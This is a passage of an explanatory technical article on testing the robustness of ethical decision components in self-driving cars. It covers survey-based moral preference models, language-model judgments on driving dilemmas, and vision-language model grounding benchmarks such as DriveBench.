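Suppose a respondent gives each survivor 1 point, adds 0.5 for a child and subtracts 0.3 for anyone crossing on red (these weights are invented). Swerving saves three adult pedestrians who are crossing on red, for a utility of 2.1. Staying on course saves the passengers, two adults and a child, for a utility of 3.5. The model gives a 20 per cent chance of swerving. If the car's software records the child as an adult, the chance rises to 29 per cent. If it instead records the red light as green, the chance rises to 38 per cent. With either error alone, staying on course is still more likely, but with both errors the utilities are equal and the chance of swerving is 50 per cent.

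A respondent answers 13 dilemmas in a session, which is too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the weights of people in the same group follow a shared bell curve. The model estimates the group's curve and each person's weights together, so each person's estimate also draws on other people's answers. It also estimates how the weights are correlated. For example, someone who values infants highly probably also values pregnant women highly.

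The researchers trained the model on eight answers from each respondent and tested it on the other five. Its predictions improved as the number of respondents grew from 4 to 128, while those of a version that treated each respondent separately did not. In a separate sample of 22,451 judgments from the United States, respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability close to 50 per cent. This suggests that the model can identify dilemmas that people find hard. A small input error is also most likely to change the model's choice in these dilemmas.

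### When the assumed pattern of values is wrong

People's values may not follow a bell curve. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) tested how much this matters, using simulated respondents. The researchers created one population whose weights followed a bell curve and five whose weights were skewed to different degrees, all with the same averages and spread. They gave the Bayesian model the true averages and spread, so it could be wrong only about the shape of the distribution.

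The researchers compared the Bayesian model with a neural network that predicted each choice directly from the scene, without estimating anyone's weights. The network predicted better when the values were skewed. The bell-curve assumption still helped, because the Bayesian model did better in every population than a third model that used only the individual's own answers. Extra training on eight answers from one person made no significant difference to the network. It had learned how the group tends to answer, so it would miss an individual's unusual views.

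This experiment tests robustness to a wrong assumption about the respondents. Every simulated respondent still added up feature values as in the model by Kim and colleagues, which real people may not do. Every count in the input was also correct, so the network's advantage is no reason to expect it to handle a mislabelled pedestrian better than the Bayesian model would.

### A value for each obstacle

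Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had people drive a virtual car. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver had either four seconds or one second to choose which to hit. There were 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups, plus an empty lane as a check. The researchers fitted three models to the choices of about 100 drivers. The first gave a separate number to each pair of obstacles, the second gave one to each obstacle, its "value of life", and the third gave one to each category, such as humans or animals.

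| Model | Numbers fitted | Choices predicted, 4 seconds | Choices predicted, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for each pair | 155 | 89.33% | 78.77% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.64% | 80.75% |
| One value for each category | 7 | 91.20% | 80.53% |

With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man had 2.12. The same kind of formula as the one above converts the difference, 0.64, into a 65.5 per cent chance that a driver would save the boy.

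The difference between two values on this scale mainly reflects how consistently drivers choose one obstacle over another. With only one second to decide, drivers hit the only obstacle when the other lane was empty in 12.0 per cent of such trials, compared with 2.8 per cent when they had four seconds. The range of values shrank by half, although the drivers had presumably not changed their minds about the worth of a life. Conversely, if every driver saved a person over a dog, the gap between the two values could grow without limit, even if each driver thought the person only slightly more important.

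The virtual setting probably matters less than the time limit. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual-reality and text versions of traffic dilemmas and found that people's decisions differed only slightly.

### When the car is unsure who is there

Respondents in the survey and in virtual reality know who is present and what will happen, as in the trolley cases, but a car has to estimate both. Suppose the car can't stop and will kill anyone it hits. A person is in one lane, and the perception system gives a probability of 0.6 that this is a child and 0.4 that it is an adult. An adult with a dog is in the other lane. The decision component uses values invented for this example: 3 for a child, 2 for an adult and 0.7 for a dog.

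| Rule | Value of the unidentified person | Value of the adult and dog | The car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 3 | 2.7 | The adult and dog |
| Expected value | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 | 2.7 | The unidentified person |

In ten such scenes, choosing by the likeliest label would lose a total value of 27, and choosing by expected value would lose 26. The expected-value rule makes the worse choice in six of the ten scenes, where it kills a child to save an adult and a dog and loses 0.3 more than the alternative each time. It still does better overall because it saves 0.7 in each of the other four. Many people would probably object to the six choices, but the survey answers can't show this because no respondent saw a character who was only 60 per cent likely to be a child.

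The choice based on the likeliest label also changes at a different probability of a child than the choice based on expected value. The first changes at 0.5, where the expected values are 2.5 and 2.7, and the second at 0.7, where the two lanes are equal. As in the earlier choice between paths A and B, a small error near 0.7 adds almost no expected loss, while a small error near 0.5 can make the label rule choose the lane with the greater expected loss.

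Testers can calculate expected values with the model by Kim and colleagues without retraining it. Its utility is a weighted sum, so entering 0.6 of a child and 0.4 of an adult gives exactly the expected utility. A neural network trained only on whole numbers of people could respond unpredictably to fractions, so it is better to run it once for each possible label, as with EthicAR.

Uncertain outcomes are harder to add. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it must either kill a dog with near certainty or take a 5 per cent risk of injuring a human. On expected value, the car should hit the dog if the injury is more than twenty times as bad as the dog's death. Their scale doesn't give that ratio, because its values come from choices between certain collisions and depend on how consistent the drivers were. A decision component that multiplied these values by collision probabilities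 would use them for something the experiment did not measure. Asking people directly about risky choices would give better data.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can answer these dilemmas in writing. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each. They calculated the nine Moral Machine preferences for each model, then measured its distance from the human answers as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. The table shows some of the models, all released or updated in 2024.

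| Model | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 |

Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to people's preferences. Llama 3.1 8B was twice as far from them as its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers over pedestrians by 0.7 in one version to favouring pedestrians by 0.7 in the next, while people favour pedestrians by about 0.1. A car that relied on this model would have switched from protecting passengers to protecting pedestrians after a routine update, even with perfect sensors.

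A single distance can also hide a reversal. A model that differs from people by 0.2 on all nine preferences has a distance of 0.6. A model that matches people on eight preferences but favours passengers by 0.5, where people favour pedestrians by 0.1, has the same distance. The nine separate preferences are therefore more useful than the single distance for a robustness test.

Many models also exaggerated preferences that people share. The GPT-4 family scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing larger groups, compared with about 0.6 for people. A stronger preference makes the model's choice depend more on the labels it receives. If perception recorded a person as a dog, a model that almost always sacrifices pets to save humans would almost always sacrifice that person.

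*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models. They ranged in size from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On average, the answers of a model ten times larger were about 21 per cent closer to people's. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering also gave answers closer to people's, especially among the small models.

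Size explained only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto used published estimates for the sizes of the proprietary ones. About 95 per cent of the configurations came from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest models now in use. Takemoto also cautions that nobody has shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgment in practice, and that the human answers come mostly from Western countries.

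The language of the prompt may matter too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) lists translation among the changes that earlier work found could alter or even invert moral judgments. If a model gives different answers in German and Japanese, it might have learned real differences between German and Japanese values, or the translation might have changed an emphasis. A tester can translate the Japanese version back into German and ask again. If the answer differs from the one to the original German text, the translation is at fault.

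### Change the wording and keep the conflict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested stability directly. They took 2,939 dilemmas posted on a Reddit forum between January and March 2025, in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways that were meant to leave the conflict itself unchanged. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments. The dilemmas are interpersonal, about matters such as a girlfriend's caffeine habit, and none of the published flip rates comes from a driving scene.

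The researchers also kept the text the same and changed the instructions, using a sample of 100 original dilemmas.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| The viewpoint of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
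| No instructions to choose a verdict | 55.0% |

The system prompt is the part of the input where a developer sets general instructions. Moving the instructions there changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude's. Without instructions, the models often gave advice instead of blaming anyone, which accounts for some of the 55 per cent in the last row.

Verdicts can also change when the input stays the same, because these models generate text partly at random. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model three times on the original text and found some disagreement in 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. They conclude that the 7.5 per cent flip rate for trivial edits is mostly noise. But their noise figure is too high for this comparison, because it counts a dilemma if any of the three runs disagrees, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the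 majority of three. When one run in three disagrees, a run picked at random differs from the majority only a third of the time. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small real effect. The effect of viewpoint is well above the noise by either measure.

Flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases. When a model had originally blamed no one, its verdict changed in 54.0 per cent of the rewritten versions, compared with 8.9 per cent when it had blamed the other party. Four models built to reason before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

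Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added irrelevant context to everyday dilemmas, such as a short account of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In dilemmas with a clearly better option, unpleasant accounts made Llama-3.2-3B over 30 per cent less likely, on average, to choose it. Neutral and pleasant accounts also made it less likely to do so, so part of the effect came from the extra text itself. GPT-4.1 was much steadier when judging other people's behaviour, with no significant shift in most comparisons. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in some of them.

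The same method would work for driving dilemmas. A tester could describe one crash from the passenger's seat and from the pavement, swap the order of the two options, or add an irrelevant detail such as the colour of a parked car. The original and each variant need several runs, so that the tester can compare how often the answer changes between versions with how often it changes between identical runs. The prompt should be exactly the one the car would use, because results from a different prompt may not apply.

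People aren't perfectly consistent either. König's lecture slides, *Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen*, summarise an online study in which viewpoint had a small effect on which choice people found acceptable. To set a fair standard for a language model, a tester could give the same rewritten dilemmas to people.

### Whether survey majorities should govern cars

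A model that predicts people's answers perfectly could still be unfit to drive, because the majority may favour something it has no right to demand. Respondents in the Moral Machine tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. The German Ethics Commission's ninth rule, which König quotes, forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident, so respondents' strong preference for sparing the young directly contradicts it.

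People's choices also depend on factors that few would write into law. König notes that drivers in virtual reality almost always spared humans over animals, but that adding an animal to one side influenced otherwise balanced choices between humans. A model trained on those choices could select which of two people dies based partly on whether an animal is next to one of them.

Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know where their rules depart from it. For example, a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect strong anger the first time a car sacrifices a child. The researchers also argue that an ethical rule is of little use if the public rejects it and refuses to use the cars.

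This reply is convincing for policy, but it doesn't support copying the survey weights into a car. Even in the simplest case, someone must also decide which principle to apply. In König's example, a car must endanger either one person or two. It could save the larger group (1 casualty on average), toss a coin between the sides (1.5), or pick one of the three people at random and protect that person's side (1.33). A survey can measure how many people prefer each rule, but the person who stands alone may reasonably ask why that should determine which rule the car follows.

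A developer who uses survey data has to remove the forbidden preferences. In the model by Kim and colleagues, an engineer can set the weights for age, gender, status and fitness to zero and inspect the result. A neural network has no separate weights for these traits, so a tester has to replace a child with an adult in many scenes and check that the choice stays the same. Removing age also removes a source of error, because a component that values children and adults equally can't change its choice when perception mistakes one for the other.

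### Why matching people's answers says little about robustness

The virtual-reality models show that accuracy and robustness are only weakly linked. When participants had four seconds to decide, the model with one value for each obstacle and the model with one value for each category predicted almost the same share of their choices, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two models equally.

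The obstacle model and the category model are equally accurate on clean scenes, but a label error can affect them differently. Suppose a boy is in one lane and a man in the other, and perception records the boy as a man. With the correct labels, the obstacle model spares the boy. With the wrong label, it gives both lanes the same value, so its choice depends on which lane the car started in. The category model counts boys and men alike as humans, so this error can't change its choice. If perception records the boy as an object instead, both models choose to hit him.

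A test with only one kind of question can also miss differences in models' aims. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to pursue its own interest and another to follow a rule it could want everyone to follow. Both consistently chose to save more lives in driving dilemmas. But the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car programmed that way if family members would be at risk, while the other version's answer stayed the same.

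A model that agrees closely with people's answers may even be more vulnerable to perception errors. To reproduce people's finer preferences, it has to distinguish a child from an adult, or a legal crossing from an illegal one, and each distinction adds a label that perception can get wrong. Giving children a high value also does not protect a child whom perception has missed.

A tester can start with dilemmas in which the model agrees with most people, then change the labels and remove characters at the error rates measured for the car's own perception system. The tester can then report how often the model sacrifices the group it had spared, with separate figures for children, other pedestrians and passengers.

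## Check whether vision-language models decide from the image

A language model given a written dilemma receives the facts of the scene in words, while a vision-language model can also get them from the car's camera images. If a vision-language model's answers stay the same when the images are dark or blurred, the model may be robust, or its answers may not depend on the images. A steady score is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a tester has measured *grounding*, the extent to which the model's answers depend on what the images show.

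None of the studies described here tested an ethical decision component in a car. The driving studies used ordinary questions about traffic, and the moral studies used dilemmas outside any driving system.

### From camera images to a driving decision

A typical model has three parts. A vision encoder divides each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the images and the question together and writes an answer piece by piece. The question might ask whether a vehicle at a given position in the front camera's image is turning or going ahead, or what the car should do next. Some models can also produce a path for the car to follow.

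The language model has learned a lot about driving from text alone, so when asked what to do near a crossing, it can write "slow down and watch for pedestrians" without using the camera image. The advice is sensible, but a car that follows it hasn't checked whether anyone is on the crossing.

Unbalanced test questions can hide a model's failure to use the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined DriveLM, a set of questions about recorded street scenes. "Going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the questions about what the car itself would do next. A model that always gave that answer would score about 78.6 per cent on those questions whether the images were clear, foggy or missing.

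### Four versions of the same question

A tester can separate robustness from missing grounding by asking each question four times.

1. Normal image: compare the model's score with the score from always choosing the commonest answer. If the model does no better, the other runs will reveal little.
2. Corrupted image: add fog, glare, blur or dirt, and keep the question the same. Give some of these images to people as well, to find out how much useful information the corruption hides.
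3. No image: replace the picture with a black frame and keep every word of the question.
4. Altered image: change one thing so that the right answer changes, for example by adding a cyclist to an empty lane.

The corrupted and missing images give four possible results.

| | Score falls without the image | Score holds without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds under corruption | Probably robust: the damaged image still contains what the model needs | Probably not grounded: the answers come from the question or from habit |
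| Score falls under corruption | Grounded but fragile: the model uses the image and suffers when it is damaged | Misled: a damaged image is worse than none |

The top-left result is only "probably" robust because a model can lose its score on black frames by declining to answer. Declining is the right response to a black frame, but it doesn't show that the model used the content of the normal image. The altered image directly tests whether it did.

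Suppose a tester has 100 scenes with a clear road, where the right answer is "go ahead", and a copy of each with a pedestrian on the crossing, where the right answer is "stop". A model that always answers "go ahead" is right on half of the 200 images, and a model that picks at random is also right on half, on average. If the tester counts only the pairs in which both answers are right, the first model scores 0 out of 100 and the second scores about 25. A high score then requires the model to use the part of the image that changed.

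### What happened when the images went black

Xie and colleagues built the DriveBench benchmark from 200 DriveLM scenes, which they chose to make the answers more balanced. Twelve models answered 1,261 questions with clean images, with images corrupted in each of 15 ways, and with black images. The corruptions covered weather, dirt on the lens, camera failure, motion blur and transmission errors. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo scored each answer and its explanation out of 100.

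The results include examples of all four patterns. In the table, "prediction" questions are about how other road users will move, "planning" questions about safe and unsafe actions, and "behaviour" questions about the car's own steering and speed.

| Model and task | Clean | Corrupted | No image | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx, prediction | 48.1 | 46.6 | 12.8 | Probably robust |
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | Probably not grounded |
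| LLaVA-NeXT, behaviour | 48.2 | 39.4 | 11.9 | Grounded but fragile |
| InternVL2, prediction | 45.5 | 37.9 | 48.9 | Misled |

There were only 61 prediction questions, so those two rows are less certain than the others. The pattern can also differ between tasks for the same model. Without images, DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on driving questions, dropped from 44.3 to 4.7 on prediction but only from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning.

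Planning scores probably held up because general advice fits most streets. In one case, GPT-4o was given a badly blurred image and asked which actions could lead to a collision with a particular object. It answered that sudden acceleration and lane changes could, which would suit almost any vehicle on almost any road. The grader gave the answer 87 out of 100.

On multiple-choice questions, a model gets no credit for a fluent explanation. Asked how a marked object was moving, GPT-4o was right for 59.0 per cent of clean images and 59.5 per cent of black ones. Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters fell from 59.0 to 56.5 per cent, and the version with 72 billion fell from 60.0 to 23.5. These questions had three options, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent. The larger Qwen2-VL model may have scored well below that on black images because it often declined to choose.

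Even the balanced questions seem to have favoured one answer. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" under every corruption, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 50.0 per cent both with and without images. If that version always gave this answer, it was right for half of these questions, and the score to beat was 50 per cent, not 33. Each question also gave the camera and the object's position in the image, and Xie and colleagues found that a model could use these to guess how the object was moving.

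The multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative because the models scored only between 23.0 and 36.5 per cent on clean images. Random choice among the four options would score about 25 per cent, so removing the image could hardly lower the models' scores.

The human results show that the corruptions did hide useful information. On clean images, people answered 93.3 per cent of the questions about moving objects correctly. Their accuracy fell considerably under corruption, while most models' accuracy barely changed.

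Mentioning the corruption in the question changed many answers and lowered accuracy for most models, by about 20 percentage points on average for LLaVA-NeXT, partly because models sometimes answered that the image was too poor to tell. A car that detects a dirty lens could therefore mention it in the question, although the effect on safety would need its own test. This would not help with every model. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 picked the right kind of weather corruption about 70 per cent of the time, but mentioning the corruption hardly changed its accuracy on driving questions.

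A correct answer can also come from the corruption itself. In one motion-blurred scene, GPT-4o correctly answered that the car was driving fast and received full marks, but Xie and colleagues attribute the answer to the blur. They could have tested this explanation by running the same scene with the car moving slowly and the same blur added.

### Change the weather and check the answer

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added the kind of altered images that DriveBench lacked. They tested six open-source models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions. They used fixed rules to derive the correct answers from the images' existing labels. Many questions concerned a driver's decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights.

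Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear-weather scenes. On average, the models changed their answers in 29.2 per cent of the comparisons, ranging from 13.4 per cent for Moondream to 39.3 per cent for PaliGemma. The researchers regard the low figures as a sign of weak grounding.

That is plausible for Moondream, but the measure counts every changed answer, whether it became right or wrong. Fog may change whether the car should turn on its headlights, but not whether the junction has a traffic light. If the right answer changes in 30 per cent of the comparisons, a perfect model would score 30, and a higher score would mean needless changes. A tester should also inspect the snow images, because an image generator made them and could have altered more than the weather.

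The clearest results concern habitual answers. The table gives the share of correct answers about weather, with the original images visible.

| Model | All questions | Right answer is "yes" | Right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM wrongly answers "no" to more than half of the questions where the answer is "yes". This error is dangerous when the question is whether a hazard requires the car to slow down. Moondream tends to answer "yes" when the answer is "no". It scored 80.2 per cent at night, when precautions are usually right, and 36.6 per cent on clear days, when they often aren't.

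A second set of questions covered junctions in the nuScenes recordings, including where other road users were and what the car should do. Judging from the published accuracies, a program that always answered "no" would have scored nearly 75 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL scored 78.8 per cent, and the other five models scored between 36.2 and 72.1.

Adding "not" to a question also made most of the models unreliable. On the weather questions, the models mostly kept their answers when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. When the new wording reversed the meaning, five of the six models were right only 36.6 to 52.2 per cent of the time, roughly chance or worse. Qwen2.5-VL reached 73.4 per cent. A developer who connects such a model to a planner should therefore check that it gives opposite answers to "Is it safe to enter?" and "Is it unsafe to enter?"

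The researchers also ran the questions with blank images. They report that models often still gave confident recommendations and sometimes declined to answer. The paper's main tables give accuracy only for runs with real images, so they don't show how accurate each model was with blank ones.

### Confidence when the image gets worse

A planner could cope with a weak answer if the model's confidence fell whenever the image stopped being useful. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using five models of 10 billion parameters or fewer. Two of them, DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, were built for driving. Alpamayo-1.5 was designed to plan a car's path but can also answer questions. The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens to images from four sets of driving questions.

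On questions from French driving theory tests, no image corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. These questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road, so a model could answer some of them without a clear view. The study didn't test the models without images, so the steady scores could mean either that the models are robust to corruption or that they aren't basing their answers on the images.

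The second set, drawn from nuScenes, asked about the objects in the scene, including how many there were and what they were doing. Glare had a much larger effect on this set. The table gives the figures for clean images and images with glare.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error, % | Separation of right and wrong answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
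| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If Qwen3.5's gap is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent under glare, while its accuracy fell by almost a third. A planner relying on this confidence would get no warning that glare had made the answers worse.

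The last column shows how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The score takes into account how much the relevant part of the image contributed to the answer. Under glare, DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose slightly but its score separated right and wrong answers less well, so accuracy alone would have made glare look harmless for that model.

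Mammen and colleagues then tried a remedy called Visual Evidence Augmentation. It uses the model's own internal weighting of the image to emphasise the regions that seem relevant to the question, and it needs no new training. The results were mixed:

- Alpamayo-1.5 gained 6.7 to 7.8 percentage points on the driving theory questions and 3.2 to 8.5 on the nuScenes questions. It lost 1.3 to 4.1 points on a set that required estimates of distance and direction over time.
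- Qwen3.5 gained 5.5 to 8.6 points on that same set. On the nuScenes questions under glare, it regained 5.4 of the 12.6 points it had lost.
- LLaVA-OneVision lost accuracy on the nuScenes questions in every condition, by 1.2 to 4.0 points.

Higher accuracy didn't always come with more reliable confidence scores. On the driving theory questions, Alpamayo-1.5 was more accurate with the remedy, but its confidence scores were less well calibrated and separated right from wrong answers less well. The fourth set of questions supports only weak conclusions because it had just 50 questions, each worth two percentage points.

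The remedy also slows the models' answers, usually by less than a second per question, but by about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5 and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA on the questions about distance and direction. A car at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in 3 seconds, so the method might be better for checking recorded scenes offline than for deciding what to do about a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

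### What raised scores in the RoboSense challenge

In a 2025 contest based on DriveBench, teams competed to improve models' answers to driving questions when the images were corrupted. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* that the first-place team had a final score of 61.0, compared with 43.5 for the baseline. The table shows where the five winning teams gained and lost points in the second phase, which counted for 80 per cent of the final score.

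| Team | Perception, multiple choice | Prediction | Written answers about objects | Written planning answers about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.6 | 61.6 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| TQL | 53.1 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| UCAS-CSU | 84.7 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 64.2 |
| AutoRobots | 63.3 | 59.6 | 50.7 | 59.2 |
| CVML | 58.2 | 49.6 | 42.8 | 61.4 |
| UQMM | 70.4 | 65.5 | 41.5 | 51.4 |

In Kong and colleagues' table, four of the five winners scored below the baseline on multiple-choice perception and three scored below it on prediction, so these results don't support their description of consistent gains across both multiple-choice and written questions. The large gains were in written answers, which a language model graded. In DriveBench, some models earned high grades for written answers without any image, so higher grades don't establish that a model relies more on the image.

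The teams used several methods at once. TQL trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers and reasoning from a larger one, joined the six camera views in a fixed order, balanced the question types and combined several models' answers by majority vote. UCAS-CSU sorted the questions by type and gave each type its own instructions, with explanations of the camera positions and close-up crops of the relevant objects. AutoRobots sorted questions in a similar way and trained on worked reasoning. UQMM trained a driving model on corrupted images, including DriveBench's own, so the model may have improved partly because its training included the kinds of corruption used in the test.

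CVML put object classes, positions and map data from the recordings into the question. That can help a car whose other sensors supply the same information, but an accurate object list also lets the model answer without a usable image. Model size is another possible cause of the gains, because the baseline had 7 billion parameters while three winners used models with 32 or 72 billion. The results table doesn't include runs without images. Running each winning system on black frames would show how much of its gain came from the cameras.

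### Which models had which tests

The three driving studies differ in both the models and the tests, so no single result covers all of them.

| Study | Models | Corrupted images | No image | Altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 12, including GPT-4o and two built for driving | 15 kinds | Yes | No |
| Mammen and colleagues | 5 with up to 10 billion parameters, including two built for driving | 4 kinds | No | No |
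| Gangisetty and colleagues | 6 general open-source models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | No | Yes | Fog, rain and snow |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the only proprietary model among them, so the results don't show how today's strongest proprietary models would behave. Of the models built for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins were tested without images, while the newer DriveFusionQA and Alpamayo-1.5 were given only the corruption test in these studies. Dolphins scored just 8.8 out of 100 on behaviour with DriveBench's clean images, so its score without images is weak evidence about grounding.

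All three studies were open-loop, so the models' answers did not control a simulated car. A developer would need to repeat the four runs on the model used in the car, with the car's real cameras and instructions, and record the path the model chooses as well as its text output.

### When a picture changes a moral judgment

The studies so far concern models that ignore the image. A model can also give the image too much influence and make a different moral choice when it receives the same dilemma as a picture instead of text.

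*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented dilemmas to models as a short text, as a detailed caption the models had written from a picture, or as the picture itself. The pictures looked like scenes from a simple computer game, with the description of the dilemma printed in them. Comparing the caption with the picture helps separate the effect of seeing the scene from the effect of extra detail. The researchers tested four open-weight models with 8 to 90 billion parameters and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

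One experiment varied how many people an action would save and how many it would sacrifice. With text, Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10 per cent of the time when the action would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 60 per cent of the time when it would save ten and sacrifice one. With pictures, it acted 30 to 35 per cent of the time whatever the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted with text but nearly always acted with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Qwen model were more consistent.

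Reading errors are unlikely to explain these changes, because all the models could copy the printed text with over 95 per cent similarity. The result is worrying for a decision component that should respond to the number of people at risk.

When the models were given pictures, their preferences for young people over old people, and for women over men, almost disappeared. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because it departs from common human values, but it would be an improvement under the German Ethics Commission's rule against distinctions by age or gender. The preference for humans over animals also weakened considerably, which few people would welcome.

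The test's traffic content is limited. One of its three parts, with 10,240 samples, used only the trolley problem, where the vehicle is a tram. In that part, the number of lives made up about 22 per cent of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with captions and less than 5 per cent with pictures. The share for the characters' attributes rose from 58 to 95 per cent. Because these shares are relative, 95 per cent doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference.

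Symbols and writing in an image can also change a model's judgment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, gave 23 open-weight models images paired with text about a moral situation, then added misleading cues. A symbol such as a green tick or a red cross changed about 12 to 13 per cent of judgments on average. A false justification written into the image changed about 23 to 27 per cent. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' output, so the cues probably caused these changes.

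Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Symbols changed about 7 to 8 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's judgments and 22 to 25 per cent of the 30-billion-parameter version's. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Symbols changed only about 2 per cent of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's judgments, but models from this family kept answering "going ahead" in DriveBench, so it may have ignored the symbols because it made little use of the image.

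The remedies need more testing. Liu and colleagues tried instructions that stressed safety, asked the model to correct itself or removed harmful content from the input. They report a partial recovery of moral stability in their abstract but call simple measures largely ineffective in their introduction.

The study used a general moral benchmark, and its main results cover personal, interpersonal and societal matters, with no separate figure for traffic. It doesn't show that a tick on a billboard would make a car pass closer to a cyclist. A car may also have a planner that limits the effect of the model's answer. Both moral studies do show that a developer can't assume a model that passes written dilemmas will make the same choices from pictures.

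A tester can use ordinary street scenes to check whether a model decides from the image. In one scene, the car could either wait behind a cyclist or pass close to her as a lorry approaches. The tester could present this scene as text, as a caption and as camera images, then add a background poster showing a tick, a cross or a plain grey circle. The grey circle is a control, because any addition might change some answers, as irrelevant text did in the written dilemmas. These posters test everyday distractions, and images optimised to deceive the model require a separate test. The final version should move the lorry closer, so that waiting is clearly right and a model that always passes the cyclist can't score well.

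## Find rare scenes and judge the choices made in them

Testing a decision component on rare scenes requires finding or building them and then deciding which choices in them are good. Of the work described here, only EthicAR's training method concerns an ethical decision component. The other studies tested ordinary driving software.

### Three kinds of rarity

An *unfamiliar object* is one that the software has rarely or never encountered. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare scenes, gives a flock of birds and a falling scooter as examples. A planner may have no class, mass or injury constants for such an object, and a flock has no clear edge from which to measure distance.

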